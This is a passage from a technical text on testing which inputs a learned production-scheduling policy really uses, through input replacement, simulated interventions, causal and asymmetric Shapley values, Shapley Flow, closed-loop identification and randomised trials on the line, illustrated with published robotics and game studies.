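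The engineer can prevent this mistake by restoring demand to 1.4, leaving the buffer at its new value and running the policy again. The action is still different, so the change in demand was unnecessary. Restoring each changed input in turn, and then combinations of them, reduces a realistic counterfactual to the changes that the policy responds to. The plant may be unable to reach this reduced state, so the planner needs to know that the realistic version is a proposal for the shop floor and the reduced version describes the policy.

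### Replacing an input for a whole run

A small change in action at a critical moment may stop the production line, while other changes may do no harm. To measure the harm, the engineer replaces one input at every decision of a simulated run and compares the total reward, or return, with that of a normal run. The simulated plant keeps responding to the policy's actions, so early mistakes affect later states.

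Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, used this test to check attributions. They trained agents for six simulated control tasks, a lunar lander and five walking or swimming robots. For each agent, they computed KernelSHAP values at 1,000 states. To get one importance score per input, they averaged the absolute values for each action, divided by that action's standard deviation, and averaged the results over all actions. For each input, they then ran the agent for 100 episodes with that input fixed at its average value. If the scores reflect which inputs the agent needs, fixing higher-scoring inputs should give lower returns, so the correlation between score and return should be close to −1.

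| Task | Number of inputs | Correlation between importance and remaining return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.829 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 |

Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that SHAP is a valuable tool for such agents but advise caution in interpreting its importance scores. Their caution deserves more weight than their endorsement, because importance explains between 28 and 47 per cent of the variation in return in the three tasks with at least 17 inputs. The strongest correlations come from tasks with only eight inputs, so they are imprecise. For the lander, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.30 to −0.97.

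In Hopper, a one-legged robot, replacing any input caused nearly the same collapse, whatever the input's attribution score. Yet most Hopper agents retrained from the start with one input set to zero reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent with all inputs. The original agent therefore depended on inputs that were largely unnecessary for the task.

Some inputs in the other tasks also had low scores but proved crucial. In recordings of these runs, the robot fell over or the episode ended early because a reading left its permitted range. An input may have little effect on the average action but still keep the robot upright at a few moments. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that such cases are more common where a small error can cause irreversible failure, and they mention interactions between inputs as another possible cause. A scheduler is similarly vulnerable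 if one late lot can stop a final assembly station.

Average returns can also hide a split between successful and failed episodes. When the researchers fixed the input for the angle of Swimmer's front tip, some episodes went very well and others failed completely. The agent still received the tip's turning speed, which is zero at both ends of the movement, so the speed did not show which side the tip was on.

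The same study warns against misreading attributions over time. The SHAP value for one of Swimmer's velocities jumps between positive and negative during a stroke because the action jumps at the same moments, and the SHAP values must add up to the action's difference from its average. These jumps look like sudden changes in how the agent uses the velocity, but the velocity contributes strongly throughout, in whichever direction the action goes.

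For the Miele policy, an engineer could replace the buffer duration of product 5 during a simulated week and record the extra idle time and setup effort. The result depends on the replacement value. A constant average hides every shortage, a frozen last reading simulates a stuck sensor, and a value from another logged state keeps the usual variation but loses its timing. The average of a flag is a fraction that the policy has never received, so the engineer should use a real flag setting from another state.

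Replacing inputs one at a time can miss their influence when two of them carry the same information. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several inputs together often destroyed performance even when hiding each alone had little effect. For example, suppose demand d and buffer b both average zero, d = −b in every state, and a linear policy starts one lot of product 5 whenever (d − b)/2 is above zero. Fixing b at its average leaves d/2, and fixing d leaves −b/2. Both have the same sign as the original expression, so every decision and the return stay the same. Fixing both inputs makes the expression zero in every state, so the policy never starts a lot.

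## Testing influence by changing the plant or its simulation

Overwriting a number in the policy's input doesn't change the stock on the shop floor. To find out what the scheduler would do with less of product 5 in the buffer, an engineer has to remove some and let everything that depends on the stock respond. Doing this in a simulation takes little effort and doesn't idle any assembly stations.

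### Two copies of one state

On the Miele line, the experiment would have five steps:

1. Pause the simulation just before a decision and copy its full state, including stocks, unfinished lots, remaining schedules and anything the policy remembers.
2. Remove 100 units of product 5 from the buffer in one copy and leave the other copy alone.
3. Let the simulation recalculate buffer duration, fill level and the two net demand figures from the new stock.
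4. Query the policy in both copies and compare the probabilities of the eight products.
5. Run both copies to the end of the week under the same orders and random events, and compare the actions, idle time and setup effort.

Comparing the probabilities measures the plant influence of the stock on the next action. The engineer changes the stock record and the simulation's formulas recompute the inputs that depend on it, so the inputs can't contradict each other. The new state may not appear in the log, but it is possible, since a quality inspector could reject 100 units on any afternoon.

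The random events have to match because idle time varies from week to week anyway. If A and B are the idle times of the two runs, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose idle time in each run has a standard deviation of 30 minutes. If the two runs have independent random events, the difference in idle time between them has a standard deviation of about 42 minutes. If shared events give the runs a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is about 13 minutes, and the engineer needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

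Even when both runs start from the same random seed, they may not get the same random events. If the whole simulation draws from one stream of random numbers, an extra lot in one run can use up the number that decides a machine breakdown in the other. Giving each machine and each kind of event its own stream prevents this. A policy that draws its actions at random should have its own stream too.

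### Effects that return through later buffers

The next action can stay the same while the rest of the week changes. If the policy is in the middle of a long run of product 5, removing 100 units won't change the next lot. But the run may last two lots longer, so the stock of product 8 falls further than it otherwise would.

The engineer can separate these effects by controlling the actions in the changed copy. The idle times below are invented.

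| Stock of product 5 on Monday | Actions | Idle time over the week |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | the policy chooses | 20 minutes |
| 100 units fewer | all copied from the unchanged run | 80 minutes |
| 100 units fewer | first one copied, then the policy chooses | 35 minutes |
| 100 units fewer | the policy chooses | 30 minutes |

In this example, the missing stock would add 60 minutes if the policy never reacted to it. The policy's reaction saves 50 of those minutes, but only 5 of the 50 depend on the first decision. An engineer who looked only at the next action would miss most of the policy's response.

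Copying a plan can fail if the engineer adds stock instead of removing it, because some of the copied lots may no longer fit in the buffer. Once the two copies have chosen different products, their later decisions happen at different times, so it makes more sense to compare daily totals than individual decisions.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the running example, the stock of product 5 affects the next action through the buffer figure and through net demand. Let f(b, n) be the policy's output when the buffer figure is b and net demand is n. With a gross demand of 300, removing 100 units changes b from 200 to 100 and n from 100 to 200. The three effects are:

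- *Total effect*: f(100, 200) − f(200, 100). Both figures update.
- *Direct effect*: f(100, 100) − f(200, 100). The buffer figure updates, and the engineer freezes net demand at its old value.
- *Indirect effect*: f(200, 200) − f(200, 100). Net demand updates, and the engineer freezes the buffer figure.

The linear score whose buffer slope changed sign when gross demand replaced net demand has a total effect of +40, made up of a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect of +50. The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total in a linear policy, but they may not in a policy with thresholds, as the next table shows for five invented rules. Each rule outputs 1 to start a lot and 0 otherwise.

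| The policy starts a lot if | Total | Direct | Indirect | Total minus the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| net demand is above 150 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| buffer level is below 150 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| net demand plus buffer level is above 250 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| buffer is below 150 and net demand above 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| buffer is below 150 or net demand above 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last column is the interaction that the two-by-two test measures. Where it isn't zero, the split between direct and indirect effects is ambiguous. For example, under the rule that needs both a low buffer and high demand, the lot starts only after both figures have been updated. The whole effect therefore seems indirect if the engineer updates the buffer figure first, and direct if the engineer updates net demand first. There is no reason in the policy or the plant to prefer one order, so the engineer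 should report the interaction separately.

A policy can use the buffer figure even when the total effect is zero. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines two kinds of irrelevance. A variable is functionally null if the function never depends on it, and causally null if no intervention on it changes the distribution of the outcome. The buffer figure is functionally null under the rule that uses only net demand. The stock is causally null for the next action under the rule that adds the two figures, as long as gross demand exceeds the stock.

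On the Miele line, the stock affects the policy only through four calculated inputs. To isolate the effect through net demand, an engineer would let both demand figures update while holding buffer duration and fill level fixed. Holding any of the four fixed creates a combination of inputs that doesn't match the stock, so only the total effect, with all four inputs updating, predicts what the policy would do on the line.

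### Shapley values that use a causal graph

A simulation run tests one change at a time. Some researchers have instead built causal knowledge into the Shapley value, which yields a score for every variable at once. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the coalition value

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression for the numbers entered into a program, which don't affect one another. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real quantities, so setting the stock also changes net demand. They split each variable's contribution into a direct and an indirect part and note that marginal Shapley values contain only the direct part.

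Exact values require a complete causal model, which few people have. Heskes and colleagues therefore accept a partial order, in which the user sorts the variables into groups, with causes in earlier groups than their effects. The user must also specify why the variables within a group are correlated, because setting one changes the others if they affect one another, but not if they only share a common cause. The software estimates the strength of the relationships from data. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, takes the same information as input.

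Asymmetric Shapley values (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keep the conditional coalition value but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. The scores still add up to the output's difference from its average, but two variables that contribute equally to every coalition can get different scores. A single known cause is enough to use the method. In one experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and put age, sex, race and native country before the other eight variables. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

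The standardised linear example shows how much the assumed graph matters. Suppose the policy uses only net demand. Net demand is 1.4 standard deviations above its mean, the stock is 1.5 below its mean, and their correlation is −0.9. The policy's score is 1.4, and the marginal values are 0 for the stock and 1.4 for net demand under any graph. Heskes and colleagues' formulas give the following values for four possible graphs.

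| Assumed relationship | Causal: stock | Causal: net demand | Asymmetric: stock | Asymmetric: net demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stock affects net demand | 0.675 | 0.725 | 1.35 | 0.05 |
| net demand affects stock | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| a common cause affects both | 0 | 1.4 | 0.675 | 0.725 |
| each affects the other | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.725 |

All four graphs fit the same data on stock and net demand, so a wrong choice can't be detected from the log. A wrong graph can also give credit to a variable that has no influence. For a policy that uses only the buffer, the correct graph gives causal values of 1.5 for the stock and 0 for net demand. Reversing the arrow changes them to 0.87 and 0.63, even though overwriting the demand figure or adding orders would not change this policy's score.

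Leaving out a common cause can also give a wrong answer. On the line, a surge of orders raises net demand and empties the buffer. Suppose gross demand and stock each have a standard deviation of 50 units and a correlation of −0.5. Removing one unit of stock raises net demand by one unit. In the log, however, net demand is on average 1.5 units higher when stock is one unit lower. Software that estimates the response from this log would overstate the stock's effect on net demand by half, unless the user lists gross demand as an earlier cause.

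Heskes and colleagues demonstrate another weakness of asymmetric values with a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a Shapley value of 1/4. If the user declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even if the causal link between the inputs has zero strength. The causal values stay at 1/4.

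Even with the correct graph, a causal Shapley value differs from the total effect. In the top row of the table, setting the stock changes the expected score by 1.35, but the stock's causal Shapley value is only 0.675, because in half of the orderings net demand is already known when the stock is added. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that a variable loses credit simply because the list of variables also includes its effects. An engineer deciding how much stock to hold would do better with the total effect from a simulation.

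### Scoring the arrows

Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the variables. It starts from a background state and sends the current state's values along the paths from the graph's root causes to the output, one path at a time. Each resulting change in the output is credited to every arrow on that path. The algorithm then averages the credits over the possible orders of the paths.

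For the linear score 0.1·b + 0.5·n, suppose the background state has a stock of 200 and a gross demand of 300, and the current state has a stock of 100 and a gross demand of 400. Net demand rises from 100 to 300 and the score from 70 to 160. The arrows get these values:

- from stock directly to the score: −10
- from stock to net demand: +50
- from gross demand to net demand: +50
- from net demand to the score: +100

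The credit entering net demand equals the credit leaving it. The two arrows from the stock add up to its total effect of +40, and the engineer can still see that the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, which a single score for the stock would not show.

Averaging over orders is necessary because inputs can interact. Wang and colleagues consider a function that returns 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, testing one arrow at a time would give both a score of zero. But averaging hides the ambiguity described above. For the rule that needs both a low buffer and high demand, each path from the stock would get half the credit, and the scores wouldn't show that neither path alone can start a lot.

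In tests on linear models, Shapley Flow recovered the direct and indirect effects with no error. Marginal Shapley values were also exact for direct effects but missed the indirect ones. Wang and colleagues calculated the correct answers from the same graph they gave the algorithm, so the tests confirm that it works with a correct graph but don't show how it performs with a wrong one. They describe their own graph for a health survey as an oversimplification.

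The method requires the complete graph, and the graph can't contain loops. Within one decision, both requirements are realistic for the Miele line because engineers wrote the formulas. Over several decisions, today's stock affects tomorrow's through the policy's action, so each decision needs its own copy of every variable. A log of 103 decisions with 33 inputs each needs 3,399 input nodes, so running the simulation twice is easier.

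### A robot arm and a lever

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared KernelSHAP with causal Shapley values on a learned controller for a robot arm that moves a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. The policy's eight inputs are three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The joint angles largely determine the distances, much as stock helps determine net demand.

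The researchers trained the policy in two simulators and recorded 15 episodes on the real robot. Their causal order put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the distances, then the lever's current angle. They assumed that no common cause affects these variables. They acknowledge that the target angle has no causal link to the other inputs and is in the order only because the software requires a place for it. They also acknowledge that the order implies the joints affect the gripper opening, which is not necessarily true.

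They explained the policy's actions at three moments, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. Causal Shapley values generally assigned more attribution to the joint angles, while KernelSHAP assigned more to the distances. When the arm pulled the lever, the two distances accounted for over half of the total KernelSHAP attribution for three of the four actions.

Remman and colleagues conclude that explanations that use causal knowledge can agree better with human intuition. They reason that the joint angles should score highly because it is difficult to control an arm without knowing where it is. But the policy could work out the arm's position partly from the distances, so this intuition can't show which inputs the policy uses. The researchers could have checked in their simulators by overwriting the distances while holding the joint angles fixed, and by moving the joints and letting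 the distances update, but they report neither test.

One result suggests that the researchers' graph was wrong. At the moment of grasping, the lever's current angle had the lowest causal Shapley value overall. The researchers call this curious because the policy needs to know where the lever is, and they suspect that the method moved the credit to variables earlier in the order. Before the grasp, the arm has not moved the lever. The policy moves the arm to where the lever is, so the lever's angle affects the joint angles, the reverse of the assumed order. A scheduling log contains similar relationships, because the policy's past actions produced much of the correlation between its inputs.

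### Changing the game state or the actions

Researchers have used interventions to check explanations of learned policies. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied saliency maps, heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. Among 90 papers, they found 46 claims that relied on such maps. Forty proposed an explanation of an agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

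Atrey and colleagues' best-known example is Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The heatmap for one trained agent was bright around a gap in the wall, which seemed to support the popular idea that such agents learn to aim at gaps. Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game that let them set the position of every object. They moved the gap by reflecting the bricks, and in another test they also reflected the ball and paddle. The bright area did not follow the gap. This weakens the heatmap as evidence that the agent aims at gaps, but it doesn't show where the agent aims, because the test tracked the heatmap rather than the agent's actions.

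Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game and used the game to render the image, just as the stock experiment changes the stock and uses the simulation to calculate the inputs. They also warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change something else that matters. For example, removing 100 units of product 5 also frees space in the buffer, and the policy may react to the lower fill level. An engineer who wants to test only the shortage could restore the fill level by adding 100 units of a product that has no orders, although this lengthens that product's buffer duration.

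*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer approach, which adds a small random shift to every action before the environment carries it out. The researchers record the states, actions, shifts and total reward of many episodes, and use them to learn a simplified causal model. The model has one cause, which summarises the states and actions, and one effect, the total reward. They train it to respond to the shifts as the full system does. They applied the method to a pendulum and a table tennis robot, and report that it uncovered biases and failure modes.

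This method finds behaviour that affects the reward, but it doesn't identify the variables that drive that behaviour. It could reveal that a compressor policy wastes energy by speeding up the compressor too late, without showing whether falling pressure or a rising forecast triggered the change. It also suits actions that can change by small amounts, such as setting a motor speed, rather than discrete choices, such as a scheduler picking one of eight products.

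Kekić and colleagues prove that if the simplified model matches the full one exactly, the simplified cause is unique apart from its scale and zero point. The proof requires the states and actions to have random noise with a joint probability density. When the states include stock, gross demand and net demand, a formula fixes net demand, so it has no noise of its own and the guarantee doesn't cover that set of variables. The proof also involves shifts to every state and action, while the procedure for policies shifts only the actions.

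### When only operating logs exist

Sometimes the engineer can neither simulate the plant nor query the policy. A supplier may have delivered a sealed controller, leaving the plant with only records of states and actions. Closed-loop identification means estimating a model from data recorded while a controller is running. It is difficult because the controller chooses the action based on the state.

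To see why, suppose that x is the stock relative to its mean, a is the amount produced relative to its mean, and the next stock is A·x + B·a plus noise. The controller always sets a = −K·x. For any number λ,

(A + λK)·x + (B + λ)·a = A·x + B·a + λ(K·x + a)

and the last bracket is zero in every record. Countless pairs of A and B therefore fit the log equally well, and more data of the same kind can't narrow them down. An engineer who doesn't know B can't predict how the stock would respond to a different production plan.

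Adding a small random term e to each action solves this problem if e is independent of the state. With a = −K·x + e, the bracket equals e, and the relationship between e and the next stock gives B. A stochastic policy already provides some of this variation, because it sometimes makes different products in the same state.

The inputs must vary to show which ones the policy uses. Random extra lots change the later stock, but they can't separate its effect from that of net demand while orders stay constant. If the policy also takes gross demand as an input, varying the orders is still not enough to separate the effects.

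One might fit a substitute model that predicts the logged actions from the states, then test it by changing its inputs. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* proves when such a test identifies the direct causes of an outcome. The model must reproduce the conditional probabilities exactly, the data must include all the relevant variables, no input may be a consequence of the outcome, and every statistical independence in the data must follow from the causal graph. A scheduling log can easily break these conditions. If the software records the flag for the last product just after the decision, the flag is a consequence of the action. The formula for net demand also creates independences that the graph doesn't imply, since net demand adds no information once stock and gross demand are known.

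In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the effects of interventions from a table of observations alone. They generated artificial tables from random causal models, so they could calculate the true effect of changing each variable. They trained a neural network to predict these effects from the tables. For each variable in a new table, the network estimates how much the average outcome would change if someone raised that variable from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

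Several causal models can fit the same data, and the network does not solve this problem. Flaxman and colleagues show that, with perfect training and unlimited data, it would return an average over all the models that fit, weighted by how common they were in its training. The answer is correct only if those models agree on the effects. A user must therefore assume that the plant resembles the artificial models and that the data are enough to determine the effects.

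On new artificial tables with five variables, FADO's estimated effects had a correlation with the true effects of 0.98 for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, 0.79 with Gaussian noise and 0.83 with hidden common causes. SHAP reached about 0.5 in each case. The tables resembled FADO's training data, which favours FADO. A harder test used data from a real experiment in which a company sent marketing emails to randomly chosen customers, with a noisy copy of the outcome added as another variable. Changing the copy could not affect the outcome, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03 standard deviations and the email's at −0.01. Across 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results.

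FADO also often assigned sizeable effects to variables that were only correlated with a true cause. In one set of linear tests, it gave these variables an average effect of 0.53, while an ordinary regression on all the variables gave them 0.01. This is a serious weakness for separating the effects of stock and net demand. Flaxman and colleagues recommend the method for ranking variables, not for estimating the size of their effects.

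FADO also treats the rows of a log as interchangeable, but a scheduler's successive decisions depend on one another because today's stock follows from yesterday's lots. The researchers suggest resampling the rows to find the least certain estimates, and in their tests the uncertain estimates tended to have larger errors. But in a very long log, resampling would hardly change the estimates, even if several causal models still fitted the data. A ranking from FADO can't replace a trial, but it could help an engineer choose which stocks to change first in one.

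### A trial on the working line

Many plants set a target for the stock of each product. In a safe trial, a computer could randomly set the target for product 5 at 190, 200 or 210 units, keep it there for a few days and then draw again. Because the target is random, periods with high and low targets should have similar orders on average, so a consistent difference in the policy's choices would be an effect of the target.

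The Miele policy does not take a stock target as an input. To test this policy, planners could move 20 units of product 5 into a reserve on randomly chosen days and remove them from the stock record, so that buffer duration, fill level and net demand all update. If a final assembly station were about to run out, workers could bring the units back. Planners should set a minimum buffer duration in advance and end the day's test if the buffer falls to that level.

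The engineer should compare periods by the target the computer assigned, because the actual stock also depends on orders and on the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target 10 units higher raises the average stock by 8 units and lowers the probability of making product 5 by 0.04. Dividing 0.04 by 8 gives a reduction of 0.005 per unit of stock. This calculation is valid only if the target affects the action through the stock alone. That condition fails if the software adds the target when it calculates net demand, because the policy then reacts before the stock changes.

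Small changes are safe, but their effects take a long time to measure. Suppose the number of lots of product 5 per shift has a standard deviation of 4, and the engineer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one lot between two targets. A standard calculation gives about 250 shifts for each target, or 500 in total. With two shifts a day, the trial would last 250 working days, even if every shift were an independent observation. Detecting half the difference would take four times as long, and by then someone may have retrained the policy. If the engineer can read the policy's action probabilities at each decision, the trial can be shorter, because the probabilities contain less random variation than the actions.

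Stock also carries over from one period to the next, so the first day or two after each change reflect both the old target and the new one. Excluding these days makes the trial even longer. Because a single station makes all eight products, making more lots of product 5 leaves less time for the others. An effect measured while the other seven targets stay fixed may not hold if planners raise all eight, since the station may lack the capacity to meet them.

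A simulation can help the engineer choose safe targets, but if its setup times are too short, it may show the station meeting targets that the real one can't. The engineer can check for such errors by entering the trial's targets and orders into the simulation and comparing its predictions with what happened on the line. If they disagree, the simulated results for larger changes are doubtful too. Even if they agree, the trial only tested changes of 10 or 20 units, so the match is weak evidence about what would happen if 100 units disappeared.
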